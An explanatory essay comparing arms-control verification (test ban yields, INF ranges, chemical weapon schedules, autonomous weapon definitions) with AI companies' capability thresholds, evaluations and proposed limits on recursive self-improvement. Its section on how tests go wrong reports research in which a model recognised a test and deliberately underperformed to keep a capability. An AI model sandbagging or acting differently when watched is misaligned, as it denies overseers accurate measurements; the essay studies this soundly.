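Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claim. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the difference between the sites. But it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

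With the published constants, the full correction at 150 kilotons is about 0.4 magnitude units. If analysts subtracted only 0.2, a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would still look like a test of about 265 kilotons. The real American figures may have differed, but the error was in the same direction.

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Commentators made the same charge, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) presented the violations as fact. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still have estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine find that all of them fall within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

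Officials also misdescribed the scatter in seismic estimates. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might actually be 300. That was possible, but the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less was under one in 40. The test was just as likely to measure more than 600, and a government planning to cheat could not control which way the error went.

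Analysts can reduce random scatter by combining independent methods. If each has an uncertainty factor K and there are Z of them, the combined factor is:

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

Combining three methods that each have an uncertainty factor of two reduces the factor to about 1.5. In Nevada, three kinds of seismic measurement with factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 gave a combined factor of 1.33. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated, so combining measurements can't remove an error they all share, such as a wrong correction for the test site. To remove a shared error, analysts need to calibrate the seismic measurements against an explosion of known yield at the same site.

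The treaty had provided for this by requiring each side to hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area once both had ratified. Senators withheld approval partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, but the data that would have improved the measurements were not due until after ratification. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

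The critics of the American position had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two accounts are not independent, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which was setting up seismic stations near the Soviet site. But several government reviews had also found no technical basis for the charges, and in 1990 the Bush administration softened its wording to say that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

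### A joint experiment and an allowance for mistakes

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable can shift the estimate by 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well.

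In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. CORRTEX measurements of the American test gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The estimate from distant Soviet seismic stations was 140, the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test conformed to the treaty, and it was probably right, because the highest CORRTEX reading was only 16 percent above the planned yield, well within the method's uncertainty. The US government had been less lenient when interpreting measurements of Soviet tests.

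From the start, the two governments had accepted that "slight, unintended breaches" might happen. Under their understanding, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, one or two a year would not count as violations, but they would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The stated reason was that yields are hard to *predict*. A designer who aimed at 145 kilotons might get 155. The understanding did not mention errors in measuring a yield, such as the other side measuring a 145-kiloton test as 250, which was closer to the actual dispute.

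According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the joint experiments led to ratification. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990 and provided for on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, on 24 October.

### What a missile did and what it could do

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty.

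A missile's range depends on its load, its route and how much fuel it burns, so the treaty had to define range. The text published by the Reagan Library (1987) defines it separately for ballistic and cruise missiles. The range of a new ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight after its engines stop, is the longest distance "to which it has been tested". The range of a new cruise missile, which flies under power like a small aircraft, is the longest distance it can cover in its standard design before it runs out of fuel.

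Suppose a ballistic missile and a cruise missile could each fly 2,000 kilometres, but neither has flown farther than 480 in a test. The treaty allows the ballistic missile because it counts the longest test flight, but bans the cruise missile because it counts how far that missile could fly. The cruise missile rule reflects the danger better, because a country could easily test such a missile with its tank half full. But it is harder to apply, since a foreign observer can track a flight but can't see how much fuel was left.

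Another clause let either side test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land without the missile counting as land-based, provided the launcher was used only for testing and the missile was not "to be used in a ground-based mode". A country developing a missile for its submarines could therefore test it on land. The exemption depended partly on how the country intended to use the missile.

The United States believed that Russia had exploited this exemption to develop the 9M729 missile. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as it could have done with a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible by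 itself, but together they gave Russia a missile of banned range that it could fire from a truck.

Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its designation, and then denied that it could fly as far as the United States claimed. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that Russian officials said a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 they showed foreign officers the missile's canister and said that the extra length held a bigger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, objecting that the missile's range could not be determined from a canister on display.

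At that briefing the chief of Russia's missile and artillery forces also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site from 2008 to 2014, except intercontinental ones, had flown a shorter distance than the treaty's limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) called this "a very strong statement" because it directly contradicted the American account of the fixed-launcher tests, and argued that the United States should now say where Russia was wrong. The United States never published the flight data, and it left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

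The best public evidence on the 9M729 missile's range came from its use in war. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed in October 2025 that Russia had fired it at Ukraine, and that another official counted 23 launches since August and two in 2022. Ukrainian prosecutors say one of them flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October and killed five people near Lviv. In February 2026 a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post reported that two sets of outside experts thought photographs of debris probably showed the 9M729.

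This evidence, which came six years after the treaty ended, supports the American charge, but Ukraine is not a neutral source and a missile built in 2025 may differ from one tested in 2012. If the prosecutors' distance is right, it is more than double the treaty's lower limit.

Like SALT II, the INF Treaty counted by type, so once one launcher had fired a banned missile, every launcher of its type was banned. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia pointed out in 2025 that this rule would have covered every American HIMARS rocket launcher, because the US Army had used HIMARS to test its new Precision Strike Missile. If the treaty had still been in force, a single test could have made all HIMARS launchers illegal, even though they also fire shorter-range rockets and the United States has supplied them to several allies.

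### How three companies word their lines

AI companies' capability thresholds resemble the rule for cruise missiles. They apply to what a model could do for a determined user, although testers only ever see what it did in a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, can be set beside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

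| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower line: significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Upper line: a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one | No separate line |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help that lets a novice create a known threat. "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | "High": automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of flaws that matter in practice. "Critical": does this against many hardened systems without people |
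| Google DeepMind | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lines for biological weapons also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies differ most in what they would have to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI ask what a person with a certain level of skill could achieve with the model. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try to cause it and how good society's defences are. Two equally capable models could fall on different sides of Google DeepMind's line if one were released after a large improvement in vaccines.

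"Help" also has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper line assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 could make a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, four with free models available today and five with a new model. Novices with the new model would succeed five times as often as with the 2021 tools, but only a quarter more often than with today's free models. Without a fixed baseline year, each new model could look like a small improvement on the last, and no model would ever cross the line.

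Even the upper line leaves a lot to judgement. It covers weapons that could cause events comparable to or worse than COVID-19, and work that would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("hundreds", according to a footnote). No instrument can measure either of these the way a seismometer can measure explosive yield. For cyberattacks, the tests under the 2026 executive order are classified, so a developer outside the programme can't calculate whether its model is over the line.

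Changing a definition in a treaty also requires both parties' consent, but a company that writes its own policy can revise the thresholds it is measured against. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One of them, in May, revised the threshold for new biological weapons. Anthropic said the change was made to "better track the threat model of concern", and it may well have been an improvement.

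### From a score to a finding

No company can test a biological threshold directly, because that would mean asking a novice to make a weapon. Evaluators instead break the work into stages, such as choosing an agent, obtaining materials, growing the agent and spreading it. They write questions or harmless practical tasks for each stage, decide which scores would cause concern, and then test whether the model reaches them.

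If a model fails badly at a stage that novices can't manage alone, evaluators can argue that it is below the threshold, but passing every stage doesn't prove that it is above, because the questions may leave out the parts that are hard in a real laboratory. The test ban had a formula for converting seismic magnitude into yield, whereas nobody has constants for converting a score of 70 percent on virology questions into a number of successful attackers.

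Companies use judgement when tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version says the company cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed one. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and that third parties eventually decide which arguments are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the test results and advises the leadership.

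Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its main ones to give itself time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, although the company judged that it had not reached the main one. The margin between the two also has to be measured. Anthropic's first policy required a buffer for models trained with up to six times more effective computation, but in 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict what such models would be able to do.

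### How the tests go wrong

Tests can make a model look weaker than it is if evaluators don't draw out its best performance. Doing so, which they call elicitation, involves giving the model tools, time to reason and several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its threshold tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of many answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But elicitation can make a large difference, as in the software repairs where repeated attempts more than tripled the success rate.

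Poor elicitation biases every result in the same direction, as an incorrect site correction does. If a company runs 30 tests with the same weak setup, all 30 estimates will be too low, and averaging them would give false confidence.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

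A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that this can happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document saying that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50 percent, and the model's accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The setup was artificial, and no public case shows a model hiding a biological skill in a real threshold test. Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best, and newer ones are probably better at telling tests from real use. The comparison with nuclear tests fails here, because rock transmits a seismic wave in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

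Other tests stop working because models get too good at them. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about laboratory work. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly, against 22.1 percent for expert virologists on questions in their own fields. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved practically all of Cybench, a set of about 40 problems from hacking contests. Seismologists had a similar problem, called "clipping", when a wave was too big for the instrument and the recording cut off its top. A clipped record shows that an explosion was large but not how large. Likewise, a score near 100 percent doesn't show whether a model is just above a danger line or far beyond it.

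### Trials with people

The closest thing to a calibration shot is a human uplift trial, in which researchers give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Anthropic ran one before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with the model 63 percent:

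63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

The groups were small, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for each score, so the model's help could have multiplied the score by anywhere from 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Thresholds of "twice as good" and "five times as good" would both fall inside that range.

Having a written plan also does not mean that someone can make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks were harmless but together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

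Nine successes are too few to be good evidence that the models gave no help. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group. Across all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

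Together, the two trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped novices much more with planning than with hands-on work, a useful finding that no multiple-choice test could have produced. But the second trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, after developers had released stronger models. A test site stays calibrated for decades because the rock doesn't change, but a trial calibrates only one generation of models. A company that must decide within weeks whether to release the next generation can't wait for another trial.

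### Acting without a finding

Companies have increasingly dealt with this uncertainty by acting as though a model had crossed the line. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 "as a precaution", including better security against theft of the model and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold, but had not determined that it had. OpenAI did the same for biological risk with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In both cases it said it lacked definitive proof that the model had reached the company's "High" level.

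GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to at least the level of protection these safeguards provide at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

The seismologists of 1977 were also cautious, choosing a low correction so as not to miss a violation. This led to a decade of accusations against a government that had probably kept to the limit. Anthropic's caution looks more sensible because the company put the burden on itself. If it was wrong, it paid for some unnecessary security and blocked some harmless questions from biologists. A regulator that suspended a rival's model because it couldn't rule out a danger would be closer to the American position in the 1980s, and would need better evidence.

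Precaution also changes who gains from a bad test. A company benefits from inconclusive tests if a regulator must prove that its model is dangerous. If the company must rule the danger out, inconclusive tests count against it, so it has a reason to pay for good ones. This works only if somebody checks how well the tests bring out the model's capabilities, because a badly run test can miss a dangerous capability and still seem to rule it out convincingly.

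Developers cannot rely on such judgements indefinitely. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### Europe's route from compute to capability

The EU's AI Act is the main law that connects a compute threshold to a finding about capability. Its heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that number.

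A provider can argue for an exception when it notifies the Commission, which accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include test results, autonomy, the size of the model and its data, and the number of users. A model with more than 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation.

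Designation could close one of the gaps left by counting computation. The distilled student model in the earlier example took 8 × 10^24 operations in all, slightly too few to trigger the presumption, but the Commission could designate the model if it had acquired enough of its teacher's ability.

The definition compares a model with the best of its time, which has a stranger consequence for rebuttals. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023. A new model with the same abilities would now be far behind, so its provider could fairly say that it does not match the leaders, even though it could give a criminal just as much help as GPT-4 could in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by fixing the year of comparison. The European wording is more useful for identifying the leading models than for measuring danger.

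There appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, or of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption for a model above it. The Commission could enforce these duties only from August 2026, and most providers above the threshold are large companies with little to gain from arguing that their models are not among the most capable. The first serious case may well come from a smaller firm whose model was trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations. The firm would have to show that its model lacks certain abilities, so a test that failed to bring out the model's full abilities would help its case. The same kind of test would weaken the Commission's case for designating a model, because the Commission would have to show that the model has those abilities.

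## Categories defined by function: chemical weapons, autonomous weapons and AI that builds AI

The European Commission has to establish what an AI model can do in order to designate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, mostly avoids that kind of question, because its central definition depends on what the owner of a chemical wants it for. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and goes into many plastics, but the German army also released it from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915 to kill Allied soldiers. Because both uses involve the same gas, a chemical test can't distinguish them.

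The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and publishes its text. The Convention's definition of chemical weapons covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack, military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement.

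Since intentions are hard to inspect, the definition also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. A defence laboratory that tests gas masks can hold a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, but five tonnes would violate this condition whatever the director intended. Shells and other devices specifically designed to spread poison also count as chemical weapons, even when empty.

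A useful test of any such wording is whether two competent inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same answer. They would agree about the five tonnes of sarin but might argue for years about a pesticide factory.

### Three lists for the inspectors

The negotiators therefore added three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states declare and which plants inspectors visit. They chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their past use in war and their commercial value, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention. Some inspections also cover plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk.

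| Group | Example | Yearly amount at which a plant must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams for medical and research laboratories; a country may hold one tonne in all |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne for most ingredients, less for the most toxic chemicals |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes |
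| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

These thresholds are easy to apply. A plant that makes 31 tonnes of phosgene has to declare it, and two inspectors with the plant's records would agree that it must. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), inspectors regularly visit declared sites to check the figures, and a network of approved laboratories analyses samples. A state can also request a "challenge inspection" of another state, or an investigation of an alleged attack.

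The schedules exist only for verification. The ban covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whether or not it is listed.

### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, as negotiators were finishing the convention. He said one aim had been to make the agents from ingredients that could pass for ordinary industrial chemicals. The agents were not on any of the convention's three lists.

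In March 2018 attackers put a Novichok on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, whose partner had found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, died in July.

If the convention had only listed specific chemicals, whoever made the agent could have claimed it was legal. The general purpose criterion ruled out that defence, because putting nerve agent on a door handle has no peaceful purpose. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance within six weeks. Russia denied involvement.

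In November 2019, the members of the convention agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the lists. The four new entries, some of them covering whole families of chemicals, took effect on 7 June 2020. On 20 August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone had again used an agent that the list didn't cover, and the poisoning was again illegal anyway.

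The catch-all did much less to help inspectors find the agent before anyone used it. States had to declare every chemical weapon they owned, including unlisted ones, but few routine checks could expose a state that hid its Novichoks. Because these were unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus and fluorine, their production would have reached the declaration threshold only at 30 tonnes a year. The convention's definition of a weapons production facility also excludes plants that can make less than one tonne a year. British investigators said the perfume bottle alone held enough to kill thousands of people.

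In September 2017, Russia finished destroying the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, under OPCW verification. The Salisbury attack came five months later. A challenge inspection could in principle have looked for undeclared stocks, but no state had ever requested one.

Adding a chemical to a public list has a drawback too, since the entry shows readers what to make. Mirzayanov published the formulas of several agents in a 2008 book, and a leaked American cable from 2009 instructed diplomats to avoid discussing the book. Governments that wanted the agents controlled were reluctant to confirm which formulas were real.

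The criterion works less well when the parties disagree about a permitted purpose, because they can agree on every fact and still disagree about the law. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where militants held more than 800 hostages, killing well over 100 of the hostages. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement, which the convention permits. The treaty text from NTI forbids riot control agents "as a method of warfare" and defines them as causing effects that disappear shortly after exposure. The theatre gas plainly didn't fit that definition, but the convention permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which could be read to allow other agents too. It took until 2021 for the convention's members to decide, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement.

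A purpose test would not carry over well to developers of general AI models. Someone who stockpiles poison usually plans to use it, but a model's developer may have harmless intentions while a very small fraction of its users do not. The test is better suited to laws against misuse. The combination of a broad rule with a short list for routine checks does carry over. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, since the 10^25 presumption covers most of the models that need attention and the Commission can designate others below it. The Commission doesn't have to prove anyone's intentions, but it does have to learn that such a model exists, which was also the weakness in the case of the Novichoks.

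### One munition, four definitions

In an autonomous weapon, a machine rather than a person chooses the target. Purpose doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary weapon, since both exist to destroy targets. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how to define this difference, and their proposed definitions produce very different classifications of the same weapon.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, is a good test case. It is a loitering munition, meaning it circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A crew programs a search area and launches it. The drone detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives into a radar that matches, without anyone approving the particular target.

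The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Harpy fits that description. But the directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If the crew knows of three enemy radars in a valley and sends a Harpy to attack them, officials might disagree about whether the crew selected a specific target group or only an area.

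In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a definition based on what the user knows. Under it, an autonomous weapon strikes in response to its sensors, using a general "target profile", so the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The Harpy fits this definition too, with radar signals as the profile. So does a landmine, which strikes whatever is heavy enough to set it off, and the Red Cross accepts that mines are a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon.

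China's 2018 paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics of an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point during its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, falls outside this definition because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

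The UN group of government experts has worked from a draft that resembles the American wording. The 2025 version defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a person intervening in those tasks. This covers the Harpy. Because of the words "and/or", it could also cover an ordinary homing missile that itself identifies the tank a pilot has already chosen.

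The answers change if the same drone gets a video link and an operator:

| Definition | Operator must approve each target | Operator can only veto | No operator after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, with supervision | Autonomous |
| Red Cross | Outside | Probably inside | Inside |
| China | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless it meets the other conditions too |
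| UN expert group's draft | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |

All three versions could be the same aircraft with a different software setting. Inspectors examining it in a hangar could not tell which version it was, whatever definition they used. They could ask for the software and the records of past attacks, but an army could change the setting an hour after they left.

SALT II dealt with hidden differences by counting every missile of a type as MIRVed once one had flown with MIRVs. A treaty could likewise count every drone of a type as autonomous once one has attacked without approval, even in a test. This would make inspectors' answers more consistent, but it would probably cover many drones whose operators do approve every target. It would also depend on seeing the test, which would be harder than with missiles because an army can try out a new setting in a simulator, while a missile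 test crosses thousands of kilometres in view of radar.

Each definition is easier to understand alongside the rules attached to it. The American directive covers a lot of weapons, but it doesn't ban them and mainly requires senior officials to review each one before its development and again before its use. China supported a ban but defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered hardly any that anyone owned. The Red Cross used a wide definition and proposed banning unpredictable systems and those that target people, and restricting the rest. Under its plan the Harpy would probably remain legal, with limits on where and how long it could search.

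*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) finds that arms control needs simple lines that both sides understand. It cites the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success, partly because armies can still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have some of that simplicity, but a drone that hunts trucks will also kill drivers, and inspectors would have to decide whether it targets the vehicle or the person inside.

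CNAS also points out that a rule doesn't have to be logical to last. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it on enemy soldiers, even though they may shoot them. Inspectors can apply this rule because they can usually tell a riot from a war, but it is harder for them to tell whether an operator approved a target or merely failed to veto it.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

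On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

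Whether the text will be legally binding is undecided, and the answer will affect the definition. A government can accept broad wording in a voluntary code because it can also decide how the code applies to its own weapons. If the text becomes a treaty with prohibitions, the same government has a reason to want a definition closer to the Chinese list. Drafters who settle the definition first may therefore have to reopen it when they decide the text's legal force.

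### A laboratory that mostly runs itself

AI companies and legislators are now trying to define another kind of autonomy, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. People call the extreme case recursive self-improvement. The fear is that each model would build a stronger one faster than anybody could check it.

On 18 November 2026, California proposed the most direct limit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends giving the state power "to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement", which it describes as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described it more loosely as a process in which AI systems build, test and improve themselves.

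Suppose that AI agents at a company run 1,000 experiments a week and use the results to design its next model. A research director reads the design for an hour, changes one detail and approves it. The company finishes the model in six months, half the time the previous one took. This is close to self-improvement as Axios describes it, but under California's wording the company could say that the director's hour was human input.

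California's definition has the same flaw as China's definition of an autonomous weapon. If any human involvement takes a system outside the category, an owner can avoid the definition by adding a small amount. A rule could require a person to approve each experiment, but one employee working a 40-hour week would have less than two and a half minutes for each of the 1,000 approvals. Reading "without human input" as "without meaningful human input" would catch the company, but the classification would then depend on what inspectors consider meaningful.

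Another difficulty is that a cap needs a unit, as the treaty on heavy guns did. A model either can design its successor without people or it can't, so there is no obvious way to partly allow that ability. California could use its power to set the cap at zero, or it could limit something countable, such as the computation a company uses for experiments no person has reviewed.

Company frameworks mostly describe a result, such as faster progress or work that replaces a researcher's. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold at a model that improves on its researchers' 2024 baseline as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. The "Critical" threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, shortened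 to four weeks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one threshold for AI progress that accelerates substantially over historical rates, and another for a model that could fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 came closest to a formula. Its upper threshold was a speed-up that would fit two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024 into a single year. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in method, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year:

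35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000

This threshold is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the estimate of past growth. If a second inspector estimated the average at 25-fold, the threshold would be 25 × 25 = 625. A company whose effective compute grew 900-fold in a year would be above that threshold but below Anthropic's.

Applied to the imaginary laboratory, the wordings give these results:

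| Wording | The laboratory | Would two inspectors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| California's announcement | Outside, if one hour of review is human input | No, because "input" has no minimum |
| OpenAI "High" | Inside | Probably, in a case this clear |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Not fast enough; perhaps inside if the agents are superhuman researchers | On speed, probably; on skill, no |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably inside | Not near the line, because "substantially" has no number |
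| Google DeepMind, automation | Unclear | Only after trying to replace a whole team |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | About on the line, if the new model is as big an advance as the last | Only if they accept the same figure for past growth |

OpenAI's speed threshold is among the easier ones to apply, because anyone with the company's records can compare two dates. But they would have to agree that two models are a generation apart, and OpenAI chooses its models' names. The threshold can also be applied only in retrospect. By the time a company has produced new generations at five times the old speed for several months, it may have several models that nobody outside the company has examined.

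### The bills in Congress

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no category for self-improvement. But according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, large developers would have to cover decisions about internal use in their safety frameworks. This matters because a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or 90 days on a full one, with renewals. The risk has to be of mass casualties or great damage in a single incident, so the imaginary laboratory could continue unless officials could connect its speed to such an incident.

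Representative Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rival bills and calls it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July bill, the new version would not override stronger state laws, so a Californian cap could survive alongside it.

They describe one of the rivals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, as the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to build them. The office could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

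The draft doesn't define self-improvement, which may be its best feature. Each of the three things it would limit is a separate proxy, and they differ a lot in how well inspectors could apply them. Inputs are the easiest, since a company's records show how many chips it used for experiments. However, an input limit is overinclusive because it also slows research that people direct themselves. The rate of growth is closer to the danger, but limiting it requires a way to measure capability. Human oversight is closest to what people mean by self-improvement, and it brings back the case of the director with an hour to spare.

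Most of the draft would also be slow to take effect. Emergency powers would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would not begin for 18 months.

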